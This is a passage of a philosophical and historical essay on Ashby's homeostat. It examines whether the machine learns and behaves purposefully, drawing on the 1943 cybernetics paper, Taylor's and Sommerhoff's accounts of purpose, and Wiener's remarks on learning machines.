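so m = 25. With ten responses right, the system tends to improve. With forty right, it loses 0.8 of a response per trial and gains 0.5, so it gets worse. It will hover around 25 however long it goes on practising. To hold nearly all hundred, the chance of spoiling a response would have to fall from 2 per cent to about half of one per cent.

One way to reduce the damage is to keep the responses in different places, so that changing one can't affect another. Ashby calculated that if the system assigns places at random, r responses need about r² places to avoid sharing. A hundred responses have less than a one per cent chance of all being separate in a thousand places, and about a 60 per cent chance in ten thousand. By the same rule, a million responses would need about a million million places.

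The other way is to direct each correction fairly accurately to the mechanisms responsible for the error and leave the rest alone. Ashby concluded that a system that accumulates adaptations with appreciable success "must use discrimination" in distributing its corrective feedback. This requires information about which mechanisms were responsible, and he added that no general principle can make up for the lack of a channel to carry that information.

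In the designs he had considered by then, each connection carried a sign of current or recent activity, and corrections affected only connections with that sign. Shannon's mouse had a simple version of this. When it hit a wall, it changed the direction recorded for the square it was in, because only that square could be at fault. The homeostat can't do the same because its relays don't indicate which connection is at fault.

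Ashby noted in 1957 that other people were already building machines with discriminating feedback, such as Minsky's SNARC. By then he knew the requirements for accumulation, which the 1952 homeostat did not meet, and others were beginning to build machines that met them.

### Did the objectors give way?

Malapi-Nelson thinks Ashby merely repeated a doctrine that the objectors' own group already defended, and he cites a history of the movement by the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy in support. He counts a change of behaviour after coping with a changed environment as learning, and he finds the objectors' questions striking "in their naïveté". He writes that after Ashby remarked that the homeostat behaves differently, the audience's attitude changed almost immediately and they took Ashby's side.

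Retention is a matter of behaviour, which psychologists can test by counting a rat's wrong turns, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't hold. If two machines behave identically on their first attempt but differently on their second, a behaviourist can say that only one of them has learned. Young explained even his "change of state", which sounds like a claim about something internal, in terms of properties that an observer can test.

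Bigelow's 1943 paper with Rosenblueth and Wiener defined behaviour very broadly, as any externally detectable modification of an object, but this definition does not imply that all behaviour is learning.

Malapi-Nelson's order of events also conflicts with his own page references. He writes that Bigelow held out until Ashby made his remark about behaving differently, and gives the ball bearing as an example of this resistance. But he cites page 103 for Ashby's remark and page 104 for the ball bearing, so Bigelow made his sharpest objection after the reply that supposedly ended the matter.

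There is also little evidence of general agreement. Pitts said that the homeostat was a learning device, and McCulloch argued for the same conclusion. But Bigelow's "Surely" was about Shannon's mouse, and his other remark on page 105 was a question about the homeostat, which Pitts answered. Bigelow may have accepted McCulloch's comparison, and would have had good reason to, but Malapi-Nelson quotes nothing from him, Young or Wiesner that accepts it.

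Bateson asked Hutchinson whether the machine's learning was approximately the same sort as that of an ecological system, and Hutchinson replied, "Yes, definitely it is". When a new predator reaches an island, some populations crash and others grow until a combination arises that lasts. No animal has to remember anything for this to happen. An ecologist could agree that the homeostat resembles such a system and still think it is a poor model of an ant. So Hutchinson's reply, though it looks like the best evidence of a conversion, is consistent with his earlier doubt that invertebrates behave like the machine.

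Malapi-Nelson calls these the last interventions, although the session's record continues to page 108. He adds that the audience kept talking among themselves and did not let Ashby formally end his presentation. He thinks this shows enthusiasm for the homeostat, and it may, but the audience may also have disagreed about what Ashby had shown.

His reading still has some support. Ashby got Bigelow to agree that learning shows itself in behaviour, and nobody in the quoted passages proposed a test that the homeostat would fail and Shannon's mouse would pass. By the end, Ashby's allies had the stronger argument about "learning" in the limited sense that McCulloch gave it, but the quotations don't show a general surrender.

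Ashby's own verdict, "highly successful", doesn't settle the question either. He had held the attention of such a group for a whole session, with Pitts on his side, and could call that a success without having converted anyone. Malapi-Nelson quotes nothing from the journal that suggests Bigelow changed his mind.

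## Does the homeostat behave purposefully?

In the exchanges that Malapi-Nelson quotes, nobody asked Ashby whether the homeostat had a purpose. Ashby did say that the brain works "entirely for its own end", but he was replying to von Bonin, who had said that an animal perceives its environment in a pattern set by its brain, "so that it can deal with it". The two men were discussing perception, and neither applied the remark to the homeostat.

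Ashby used words that suggest purposes. He said the organism's "problem" was to turn its brain into the right operator, and he called 45° a state that the brain "must avoid". Strictly, only something that needs or wants a solution can have a problem, but engineers often talk this way about valves and pumps, and none of the critics quoted objected to Ashby's wording.

We don't know what Bigelow thought in 1952 about the homeostat's purposes. Nine years earlier, he and his co-authors had defined purposeful behaviour and given examples of machines with and without it. Their definitions have implications for the homeostat, though Bigelow may not have drawn them.

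### The classification of 1943

The definitions grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on predicting the paths of aircraft. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Rosenblueth, a physiologist, had been the chief collaborator of Cannon, who coined "homeostasis", as *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* mentions.

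Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, leave the inside of an object out of account and look only at what goes in and what comes out. They count any change that an observer can detect from outside as behaviour, which covers so much that they have to subdivide it:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes straight from outside, as it does when someone throws a stone.
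- Active behaviour is either purposeful or purposeless, and they give "random" as another word for purposeless.
- Purposeful behaviour either has feedback from the goal while it is going on or does not.
- Purposeful behaviour with feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time or ..." with another object or event.

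"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defends the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water doesn't command certain muscles to contract in a certain order, but selects the purpose, and the movements follow automatically. The paper calls this a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. This is an odd basis for a classification that ignores the internal workings of things, because we know about voluntary action mainly from our own experience.

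"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun can help someone reach a goal, but it can also be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works. The paper does, however, call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful".

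A torpedo of this kind uses feedback, a word the authors reserve for cases in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but almost immediately describe purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct. They seem to mean that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point, but not during the strike.

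### The fast loop

The homeostat's behaviour is active by the 1943 definitions, because its power supply drives the needles. An operator who pushes a needle aside does not provide the energy that brings it back. A pendulum returns with the energy that the push gave it, so its swing is passive and the question of whether it has a goal doesn't apply.

Ashby used a wider notion of goal-seeking in *Design for a Brain*. He imagined a medieval scientist who noticed that the forces on a displaced pendulum always point towards the centre and concluded that "the pendulum seeks the centre". Ashby was willing to call this behaviour goal-seeking, as long as nobody read metaphysics into it. So he and Bigelow may have had different sets of machines in mind when they talked about machines that seek a goal.

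With a good setting, the fast loop is a clear case of negative feedback. The final condition fits the definition less neatly, because a needle only reaches the middle of its own trough, whereas a torpedo reaches a ship. The fit is better when some units stand for the organism and others for its environment, because the organism's needles then settle in a definite relation to the environment's needles. Like the amoeba, the fast loop does not predict, since its currents depend only on where the needles are now.

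With a bad uniselector setting, the currents push the needles farther from the centre. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that positive feedback adds to the incoming signals and doesn't correct them, so by their definition the fast loop is not then directed at the centre. Whether the machine behaves purposefully at a given moment thus depends on the positions of its uniselectors.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, who reaches for a glass of water and carries it towards his mouth. His hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The paper compares him with a machine that overshoots a moving light, over-corrects, and finally misses it. It treats the patient as clearly having a purpose that he fails to fulfil. His case looks similar to that of a homeostat with a bad setting, but he had agreed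 to carry out the movement, so we know what he was trying to do. We can't tell whether the homeostat is failing to reach the centre or isn't trying to.

### The slow loop

The steps of a uniselector are hard to place in the classification because the needle's error controls when they begin and end but does not direct them.

The homeostat can be compared to a roulette wheel that a croupier spins again whenever the ball lands on black or zero, and leaves alone when it lands on red. With 18 red pockets out of 37, this takes about two spins on average. No single spin is directed at red, but the procedure always ends on red, and someone who watched it often enough would have good reason to say that red was its goal.

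The relay does the croupier's job in the homeostat. By the 1943 definition, a single step is purposeless, while the whole search may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, with the needles near the centre. The steps and the search are the same events, and only the length of time under consideration differs. (Wiener later praised Ashby for just this idea, of an unpurposeful random mechanism that looks for a purpose of its own.)

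The 1943 classification has no category for behaviour like this, because it treats "random" and "purposeless" as the same thing. To fix this, its authors needed only to add that a purposeful process can have random parts. They admitted that each of their divisions picks out one feature arbitrarily and lumps together whatever lacks it.

Malapi-Nelson holds that Ashby was only repeating the group's own doctrine, and adds that randomness probably did the most to establish the link between machine and living being. But in their 1943 paper, Bigelow and his co-authors had treated randomness as the opposite of purpose. Ashby was therefore adding to the doctrine when he claimed that random changes could produce behaviour like an animal's, and someone who accepted the paper could reasonably ask him to justify that claim.

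Bigelow could also accept that a machine had purposes while doubting that it learned. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined an engineer of their time building a robot that behaved roughly like an animal. They thought its movements could easily be faster and stronger than the animal's, but its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". In their view, a machine could be purposeful without learning much, so Bigelow's questions about learning in 1952 do not show that he had abandoned what he wrote about purpose.

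### Taylor's objection

Two years before the conference, the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the paper's definitions were too loose to separate purposeful things from others. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that by the paper's definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object, such as a car parked on a busy street, "behaves" if other things move around it. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but it does little to weaken the paper's account of purpose, because a parked car supplies no energy and so is not active.

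His complaint about "correlation" is more serious. The authors use the word once and never define it, and in ordinary use two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. Anything that stops moving ends up in some relationship to something else. Suppose a clock's spring runs down just as a church bell strikes noon. The clock has supplied its own energy and reached a final condition with a definite relation in time to another event. It therefore seems to have had a purpose, although the authors had used the clock as an example of an orderly machine without one.

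The authors could answer that there is no feedback because the bell has no influence on the clock. But they define feedback as control by the error "with reference to a relatively specific goal". We can't measure the error until we know the goal, and the clock shows that their definition of a goal isn't enough to identify one.

Taylor suggested a way to describe negative feedback without mentioning a goal. An object is controlled by negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose what it is doing. This avoids the circularity but is too broad. It includes a weight bouncing on a spring, since the weight stretches the spring and the spring pulls it back. Only the requirement that the behaviour be active would exclude the weight, and it seems strange for purpose to depend on where an object's energy comes from.

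The homeostat's fast feedback loop alone gives no reason to think that one needle position is more truly the machine's goal than another. Suppose someone disconnects the uniselectors and leaves the machine in a bad setting. A needle swings to the end of its trough and stays there. If the operator pushes it a little way back towards the centre and lets go, it returns to the end. The feedback is positive if we measure from the centre, but if we measure from the end of the trough, the needle corrects its error every time. We can therefore call the end of the trough the goal under this setting, just as we can call the centre the goal under another.

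With the uniselectors reconnected, the machine no longer stays in a setting that holds a needle at the end of its trough, but it does stay in one that holds the needles near the centre. The 1943 paper would call the steps of this slow loop purposeless, yet the slow loop gives us a better reason than the fast loop does to treat the centre as the goal.

### The reply

Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor the same year, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They were evidently annoyed. They list his criticisms of their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation", their claim that a system may reach a final condition, and their distinction between the vague and the general, then remark that there seems to be little in their paper to which he does not "emphatically object".

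Their reply includes the example of a car that chases a man, which the psychologist Gary Cziko quotes in *The Things We Do*. The car may have a human driver or a mechanism that guides it. If it turns whenever the man turns, a bystander will see the same pursuit in both cases. If we say that the car with a driver is chasing the man, we need some reason not to say the same of the other car.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a machine can't behave purposefully because it is a machine, but it doesn't fully answer Taylor's question about how we pick out the goal. We can easily pick out the car's goal because the man moves about and the car follows him. If he stood still and the car drove over him once, we couldn't tell a pursuit from an accident. The example works because the man's position varies, but the 1943 definition doesn't require any such variation.

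Taylor did not accept the reply. He came to think that purposeful behaviour requires something like a desire for the goal and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. The homeostat would fail even this broad test. An out-of-limits needle might pass for a very crude desire, but nothing in the machine corresponds to a belief that the next setting will work, because the relay closes in the same way whichever setting comes next.

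But such a belief is hard to detect from outside, and the bystander seems able to recognise the chase without knowing anything about the driver's beliefs.

### Sommerhoff's test

Also in 1950, the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a definition of purposeful behavior in *Analytical Biology*. The action must lead to a result, and in a range of other circumstances it would have changed to suit them and so still have led to that result.

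Sommerhoff considers an action and the circumstances at the time, both of which depend on some earlier event. If that event had been different, both the circumstances and the action would have been different. The action is directed at a result if the changed action would have matched the changed circumstances, so that the result still followed. Mismatched pairs of action and circumstances must fail to produce the result, because otherwise the matching would make no difference.

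When the man turns left, the car turns left, and it would have turned right if he had turned right. If the car had turned left when he turned right, he would have escaped. So the car is chasing him by this definition. The clock that stops at noon has no such relation to the bell, because it would have stopped at noon even if the bell had rung ten minutes late.

Ashby lists the book, along with the 1943 paper, among the references for the chapter of *Design for a Brain* in which he identifies adaptation with stability. Many years later, he and the engineer Roger Conant returned to it in a paper on regulation. They call Sommerhoff's approach perhaps the most general one and set it out as five variables: all possible outcomes, the good outcomes, the disturbances, the events in the regulator and the events in the rest of the system. For the homeostat, these would be all possible needle positions,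 the positions inside 45°, the operator's interference, the positions of the uniselectors and the connections the uniselectors don't control.

#### A ball in a bowl

A ball in a bowl seems at first to pass the test. It rolls to the bottom from the left, and it would also have done so from the right or from anywhere else below the rim. The force on it would have been different in each case but would always have pointed toward the bottom.

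But it is doubtful whether the ball has an action that could match or fail to match its circumstances. Its position and the shape of the bowl completely determine the force on it. We can describe a mismatch, such as a ball on the left with a force to the left, but none can occur in that bowl, so a match is not something the ball gets right.

In its fast loop, a single unit of the homeostat obeys the equation dx/dt = ax, where a is negative when the unit is stable. A ball near the bottom of a bowl of thick syrup obeys very nearly the same equation. If we looked only at their movements, as the 1943 paper recommends, we couldn't tell them apart. But they are built differently. In the homeostat, a wire carries the correcting current from one part to another, and someone can flip the polarity switch without moving the needle.

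Someone can also turn the bowl upside down, after which the ball rolls away from the centre. This is the same sort of change as flipping the switch, so the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Still, the bowl is the ball's surroundings, whereas the current is part of the machine's response. To apply Sommerhoff's test, we have to decide where the response ends and the circumstances begin, and there is no obvious way to do that for the ball.

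#### The search

The slow loop has a clearer division of this kind. Take a pair of units in which each pulls its own needle back with a strength of 0.5. The operator sets the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and a uniselector sets the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. The eigenvalues are −0.5 ± √(pq), where p is the uniselector's value and q is the operator's, so the pair is stable when pq is less than 0.25. With q at +0.5 or −0.5, three values of p give these results:

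| Uniselector's value | Operator's value +0.5 | Operator's value −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Needles return | Needles run away |
| 0 | Needles return | Needles return |
| +0.8 | Needles run away | Needles return |

The first and last rows show what Sommerhoff's definition requires. The uniselector can be at −0.8 or +0.8 whatever the operator does, so mismatches are possible, and they fail to keep the needles near the centre. If the operator reverses the connection while the uniselector is at −0.8, the search may end at +0.8, with the needles near the centre. If the operator had left the connection alone, the uniselector would have stayed at −0.8 and the needles would also have been near the centre.

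In the middle row, the needles return in both cases without the uniselector moving, because the machine remains stable at that setting despite the change. This would happen quite often. If the uniselector's values were spread evenly between −1 and +1, two thirds of the settings that are stable at +0.5 would still be stable after the reversal, and the uniselector would have to step in the remaining third. So a recovery is evidence of goal-directedness in the slow loop only if we know that the uniselector moved.

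A single step of the uniselector does not meet Sommerhoff's definition. In Ashby's two-unit experiment, the uniselector needed one step after the first reversal and three after the second. The first two of those three did not match the new circumstances. Only the final position matched them, because the search would have continued otherwise. Sommerhoff's definition therefore leads to the same conclusion about the slow loop as the 1943 definition, but for a better reason, since it doesn't depend on what someone may choose to interpret as a goal.

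Sommerhoff's test can also be met to different degrees, because the range of other circumstances may be wide or narrow. For the homeostat it was fairly wide, since by Ashby's account the machine recovered from everything his colleagues did to confuse it. But the range has limits. Suppose the unit on hand control pushes its own needle outward with a strength of 1, while the other unit still pulls its needle back with only 0.5. The two effects add up to more than zero, which makes the pair unstable for every value of p. The uniselector would keep stepping until someone switched the machine off. An animal in an impossible situation may also keep trying, and we wouldn't conclude that it had lost its purpose.

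### Ashby's rule

Near the start of *Design for a Brain*, Ashby states that "No teleological explanation for behaviour will be used". He will not explain an action by the end it serves, such as a later advantage to the animal or machine. He will assume throughout that the animal or machine acted as it did because its physical and chemical nature at that moment allowed nothing else.

Ashby wants to explain where behaviour that looks purposeful comes from, so it would be circular for him to assume purposes at the outset.

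Under this rule, one can't say that a cat jumps away from a hot coal because it would otherwise get burnt. One has to describe how the heat affects its skin, how its nerves carry the effect to its muscles, and how the nerves came to have connections that produce a jump. As a kitten, the cat had other connections, and on Ashby's theory those that led to burns did not last. These earlier failures therefore explain the jump, although it seemed to be explained by its later benefit.

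After the second reversal, the uniselector stepped three times, each time because the relay closed. Only the third step restored stability. The rule prevents explaining that step by saying that the uniselector "stepped in order to restore stability", since that explanation fits the first two steps equally well.

The 1943 paper does not conflict with this. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had a bad name because people took it to mean a cause that comes after its effect. They dropped that idea and kept the word for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which they considered compatible with determinism. They were classifying behaviour and deliberately ignored the object's internal workings, which Ashby wanted to understand. A person can call a torpedo's behaviour purposeful and also say that the torpedo turned left because a current moved its rudder.

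Others had tried to reconcile purpose with mechanism much earlier. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry discussed the idea in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* in 1917. The homeostat's present state doesn't reveal where it started, so we can't explain its purpose as causation read backwards. That explanation might work where a law of nature lets us calculate the past from the future as easily as the future from the past. We are tempted to say the homeostat has a goal because many starting points lead it to a similar end.

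#### Apparent purpose

Ashby had no objection to describing behaviour as purposeful. He says on the first page of his opening chapter that words such as "purposeful" and "intelligent" are hard to define, but no one doubts they refer to a real characteristic of behaviour. He describes an automatic anti-aircraft gun that uses radar pulses from both the target and its own bursting shells to bring the next shot closer. He says nobody could distinguish it from a gun with a human crew by its behaviour alone.

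In another passage, Ashby imagines someone watching a stable system take an indirect route back to its resting state. One quantity overshoots its resting value, stays beyond it while a second quantity changes, and then returns. The observer, who thinks the system is alive, exclaims "How clever!" and credits it with foresight because it went around a bar that blocked the direct route. The system's construction allowed no other path. Ashby considers it reasonable to say both that physical law leaves the system no choice and that the system has "a rudimentary skill" in finding its way back.

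Ashby treats a famous example from the psychologist William McDougall the same way. To show what marks living behaviour, McDougall contrasted a billiard ball, which stays where one puts it, with a guinea pig taken from its hole. The guinea pig runs back, turns again if someone pushes it away, and tries to get round any obstacle until it reaches its goal or is exhausted. Ashby replied that McDougall could hardly have found a clearer example of stability. The return to the hole does show stability, but a guinea pig that meets an obstacle usually tries several ways round it, which is closer to what the homeostat does with its uniselectors than to anything a pendulum does.

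Ashby explains apparent purpose as the product of parts that have none. He gives the example of an engine driver who sees a signal and has to open or close the throttle. The train's safety depends on nerve cells that have no conception of a train, a signal or an accident. "Yet the system works," he writes. Similarly, the homeostat's uniselectors have no conception of the needle's being in the centre.

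Ashby's explanation shows how a mechanism can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. This removes one argument for thinking that animals need some extra, non-mechanical ingredient, but it does not show that the homeostat has a purpose or that animals have none. Concluding that the homeostat has a purpose requires the further premise that whatever behaves like a thing with purposes has purposes too. Rosenblueth and Wiener relied on a premise of this kind in their example of the car, but Ashby's explanation works just as well without it.

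Ashby's method may have kept him from deciding whether the homeostat behaves purposefully. Rosenblueth and colleagues based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. Ashby left awareness out of his book because he thought science can deal only with what one person can demonstrate to another, though he also thought that our knowledge of our own awareness comes before all other knowledge. He believed that learning doesn't require awareness. A cyclist turning left first turns the front wheel to the right, and many experienced cyclists don't know they do this. But the cyclist does know that he wants to go left, and we can't determine from Ashby's rule or Sommerhoff's test whether anything in a homeostat corresponds to that awareness.

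## Whose goals would they be?

Something can have a goal in at least three senses. A clock serves a goal because people use it to tell the time, but it doesn't seek one. A homing torpedo seeks a goal because it keeps correcting its course towards a ship. If it turns back on the submarine that fired it, it is still seeking a ship but no longer serves the crew. A sailor on board who wants to get home alive has a goal of his own, which he would have even if it were no use to the navy.

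The homeostat served Ashby's goal of showing that a mechanism can adapt. It also seeks a goal over a whole search, since it keeps changing its setting until its needles stay near the centre. This doesn't show that the goal is the machine's own.

We can find out what purpose a thing serves by asking the people who use it, and what goal it seeks by changing its circumstances and watching what it does. It is much less clear how to tell whether a goal belongs to the thing that seeks it. One natural way to start is to ask where the goal came from.

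### Who set the limits

Ashby chose the centre of the trough as the optimum and built the relays to close at about 45° on either side. The machine then tried settings, out of 390,625 possible ones, until it found one that kept the needles inside those limits. This suggests that Ashby supplied the goal and the machine found the means, much as a taxi passenger names the address and the driver picks the route. Unlike the homeostat, though, the driver also has a goal of his own, which is to earn the fare.

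The division isn't exact. A setting can hold a needle steady away from the centre, say at 10° to the right. The fast loop will then bring the needle back to 10° whenever someone pushes it. Neither Ashby nor anyone else chose 10°. If a goal belonged to a machine whenever no designer had set it, this one would be the homeostat's own. That is hard to believe, because the 10° is an accident of the wiring, and the next hard push may change it to 4° to the left.

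A goal can be one's own even if it comes from someone else's design. A sheepdog herds because breeders chose its ancestors for herding. They had a use in mind, much as Ashby did when he set the homeostat's limits. Yet most people would say the dog itself wants to herd, and point out that it becomes restless if it can't.

For most animals, natural selection set the limits rather than a breeder. Mammals whose blood glucose fell much below about 0.07 per cent died or left fewer young, and those alive today inherited their limits from the others. The homeostat is plainly carrying out someone else's plan, but an animal that keeps its glucose within limits isn't, because natural selection has no aims.

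This is a real difference, but it shows only that nobody else has the animal's goal, not that the animal has it. Natural selection doesn't even reliably favour the animal's survival. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die within weeks. They inherit behaviour that drives their essential variables outside their limits, because their ancestors left more young that way.

Malapi-Nelson thinks that Ashby undermined his whole approach when he conceded in 1960 that natural selection supplies a complex organism's extra controls. The approach had relied on the environment for its explanations, but now the animal inherits something essential that it did not find by its own trials. That may be a fair complaint about the controls, but it is weaker against the limits, since Ashby never suggested that an animal discovers by trial and error how much glucose it needs. In his theory, the animal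 searches for behaviour that respects limits that exist before the search begins. The homeostat is a fair model of the animal in this respect.

### What the speakers' positions imply

In the passages that Malapi-Nelson quotes, none of the speakers discusses who owns the homeostat's goals, so readers have to infer what each would have said from his remarks on other subjects.

Bigelow compared the machine to a box from which a ball bearing eventually falls. If a settled homeostat has gained no more than the empty box has, it hasn't learned anything, and it presumably hasn't acquired a goal either. But Bigelow could not consistently have objected that the goal came from a designer, because his 1943 paper called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" even though engineers had built it to seek ships. He could have said that the homeostat already had a purpose in the torpedo's sense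 before the search started, and that finding a stable setting added nothing to it.

Pitts called the homeostat "a bit better" than the box, and McCulloch said that it learned in the same sense as Shannon's mouse. If we apply McCulloch's comparison to goals, the homeostat's goal is as much its own as the mouse's goal, which a person had put in the maze. Judging by comparison gives the homeostat some credit, though not much, and leaves open how much a thing needs before its goals are its own.

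Ashby's position is harder to work out. He told von Bonin that the brain "works entirely for its own end", but he also thought that the same principles apply to brains and machines. If both claims are right, either the homeostat works for its own end too, or the phrase means less than it seems to when he applies it to the brain. The second reading fits his theory better. On that reading, a brain keeps certain quantities within limits, and "its own" means only that those quantities are the brain's. Von Bonin had been talking about patterns that develop in an animal's mind, so when he said "Oh surely", he may have been agreeing to more than Ashby meant.

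The brain's goal may also differ from the animal's. Ashby was willing to count a monkey's muscles and bones as part of its cortex's environment. Someone who takes morphine for a broken ankle and then walks on it keeps a variable in the brain within limits while damaging the ankle. A brain that worked only for its own goal, in Ashby's sense, might do this all the time.

Ashby's view that an animal without its environment is an incomplete machine further complicates the question. Malapi-Nelson notes that Ashby called the homeostat "a machine within a machine" during the session. When two units stand for the animal and two for its surroundings, a successful search ends with all four needles near the centre, but nobody would say that the surroundings had achieved their goal.

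We can tell the two pairs apart without relying on Ashby's labels. When a needle goes past 45°, a unit on its uniselector switches to a new set of connections, while a unit on hand control keeps the ones it has. So the limits belong to the second pair in a way that they don't belong to the first, but only as a threshold that triggers a change, like a fuse's rating.

### Outplaying the designer

Perhaps the origin of a goal matters less than whether the machine can depart from it. Ashby's other talk at the ninth conference at first seems relevant. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists it as "Mechanical Chess Player", on pages 151 to 154 of the transactions, next to a longer paper from the same year, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?"

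Ashby was answering the old argument that a machine can do only what its designer has put into it. He excluded machines that win by calculating faster or further ahead, so if the designer can see three moves ahead, the machine is limited to three as well. To outplay its designer, it then has to judge positions better than the designer knows how to.

Ashby thought chance made this possible. The machine randomly varies how it judges positions, plays games, and keeps the variations that win. The designer must be able to recognise a win, as any beginner can, but doesn't have to know which judgements lead to one.

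The machine's extra skill comes from the games it plays, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that judging a position involves ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether to give up a pawn for an open line, and that the designer doesn't know the right answer to any of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer all ten, so picking out the best takes ten bits of information, one for each question. A game that ends in a win or a loss supplies at most one bit, so the machine needs at least ten games. In practice it needs far more, because the better player sometimes loses.

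Ashby's argument works, but it depends less on chance than his presentation suggests. A machine that tried the 1,024 combinations in order would get the same information from its opponents. The designer's advantage comes from selecting combinations by their results. Bigelow, who saw no virtue in random searching, could have accepted Ashby's conclusion and still preferred the orderly machine.

The homeostat had already outdone its designer in a small way, because Ashby could recognise a stable setting from the needles but did not know beforehand which one the machine would reach. Complexity Digest explains that he regarded self-organisation, in the sense of an inner tendency to change, as superfluous metaphysics. On this account, the designer sets the limits, chance supplies the variations and the environment tests them, so the machine's own initiative contributes nothing. Ashby therefore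 can't use the novelty of the results as evidence of an inner source of goals. But this doesn't show that the homeostat has less claim to its own goals than we do, since a person's achievements could be divided in much the same way among genes, upbringing and luck.

Ashby's second machine, DAMS, shows that a machine can do something new without becoming skilled. Malapi-Nelson writes that Ashby wanted it to surprise its designer by doing something he had not built into it. It did surprise him, but it never became good at anything.

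A chess machine that beats its designer plays better than the designer but still pursues the designer's aim. Ashby's argument depends on that aim staying fixed, because the machine improves by keeping what wins. If chance could also change what the machine counted as a win, it might start counting losses as wins. It would then succeed immediately without playing any better.

The homeostat would have the same problem if its steps could change the relays' limits as well as the connections. Suppose one trial in five puts the limit beyond the end of the trough, where no needle can reach it, and one in a hundred of the remaining trials gives a stable setting. On each trial, the machine has a 20 per cent chance of losing its limit and a 0.8 per cent chance of becoming stable with its limit intact. The search ends when either happens, so about 96 per cent of searches would end with a useless limit.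 Ashby would not have chosen that limit, but the machine would hardly have a goal of its own, since no position of the needles would count as a failure.

Animals do vary in their limits. People born unable to feel pain can burn or break a limb without noticing, and many are badly injured as children. A change in what an animal avoids doesn't change what can kill it. Unlike the homeostat, which has only one test, animals also face death, a second test they can't adjust, so natural selection can alter their limits without making them meaningless.

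### Wiener's reading of the homeostat

Wiener went further than Ashby in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). The book's passages on Ashby date from the second edition of 1954. According to Steve Heims's introduction to a later reprint, Wiener learned of Ashby's work only in the early 1950s.

Wiener compares the homeostat with Darwinian evolution. In evolution, living things vary in many directions and the badly adapted ones disappear, so the surviving forms look as though someone had intended them. In Ashby's machine, patterns far from equilibrium soon vanish and those near it last. Nobody built the system to be purposeful, but it looks so because "purposelessness is in its very nature transitory". Wiener calls this idea one of the great philosophical contributions of the day. He writes that Ashby had shown how a random mechanism without a purpose "seeks for its own purpose through a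 process of learning".

Those words could mean that the machine acts on its own behalf or that it looks for a purpose. Wiener evidently meant the second, because he goes on to say that a machine designed to avoid certain kinds of breakdown "will look for purposes which it can fulfill". Ashby had claimed less. His machine looks for settings that keep the needles inside 45°, and that purpose, if we want to call it one, was there before the search started.

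One can defend Wiener by distinguishing a general aim from a particular one. Avoiding breakdown is a very general aim, and a machine might meet it through what look like different pursuits, as one animal survives by grazing and another by hunting. But the homeostat's alternatives are only different ways of keeping four needles still. A machine would have to be much richer for a new means of avoiding breakdown to amount to a new purpose.

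Wiener himself noticed another difficulty. If a pattern looks purposeful because it lasts, then the state that lasts longest looks the most purposeful. For the universe this is maximum entropy, the uniform disorder towards which physical systems tend, and Wiener calls it "the great trivial purpose". He replies that in the meantime organisms linger in states where their parts work together in a meaningful pattern. But this reply depends on the word "meaningful", and we can't identify meaningful patterns by their persistence alone. If the relay is disconnected, a needle resting against the end of its trough may stay there as long as a needle at the centre.

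Wiener's language about purposes is also more cautious than his praise. He writes of an "appearance" of purposefulness and, a few pages later, of the "apparently purposive organism", which he says may be mechanical, biological or social. This wording gives a homeostat and an animal the same kind of apparent purpose and leaves open whether either has anything more.

Wiener expects Ashby's idea to lead to useful developments in automation, and he doesn't present his praise of Ashby as one of the book's well-known warnings about machines that learn. In a later chapter, he mentions the homeostat along with Grey Walter's photoelectric "tortoises", a hearing aid that works through touch, and an artificial lung. He turns to "another class of machines" with sinister possibilities only after discussing these, and his example is a machine that plays chess.

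His remarks about the chess machine do bear on goals. He distinguishes a constraint, which the machine can't alter, from a preference, which makes some behaviour more likely without ruling out others. If the machine can learn but the designer hasn't built in the rules of chess as constraints, it may change "without notice" into a machine that does something else altogether. With the rules built in, it can still learn tactics. He adds that bad opponents can ruin a good learning machine, as bad riders can ruin a horse.

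The homeostat's limits are constraints under this distinction, because its uniselectors can change nearly everything about how its needles influence one another but not the point at which a relay closes. The homeostat is like the chess machine with built-in rules, which may surprise its designer by how it plays but not by playing a different game. Wiener doesn't apply the distinction to Ashby's machine. Doing so would have given him a reason to take back part of what he said about its search for a purpose.

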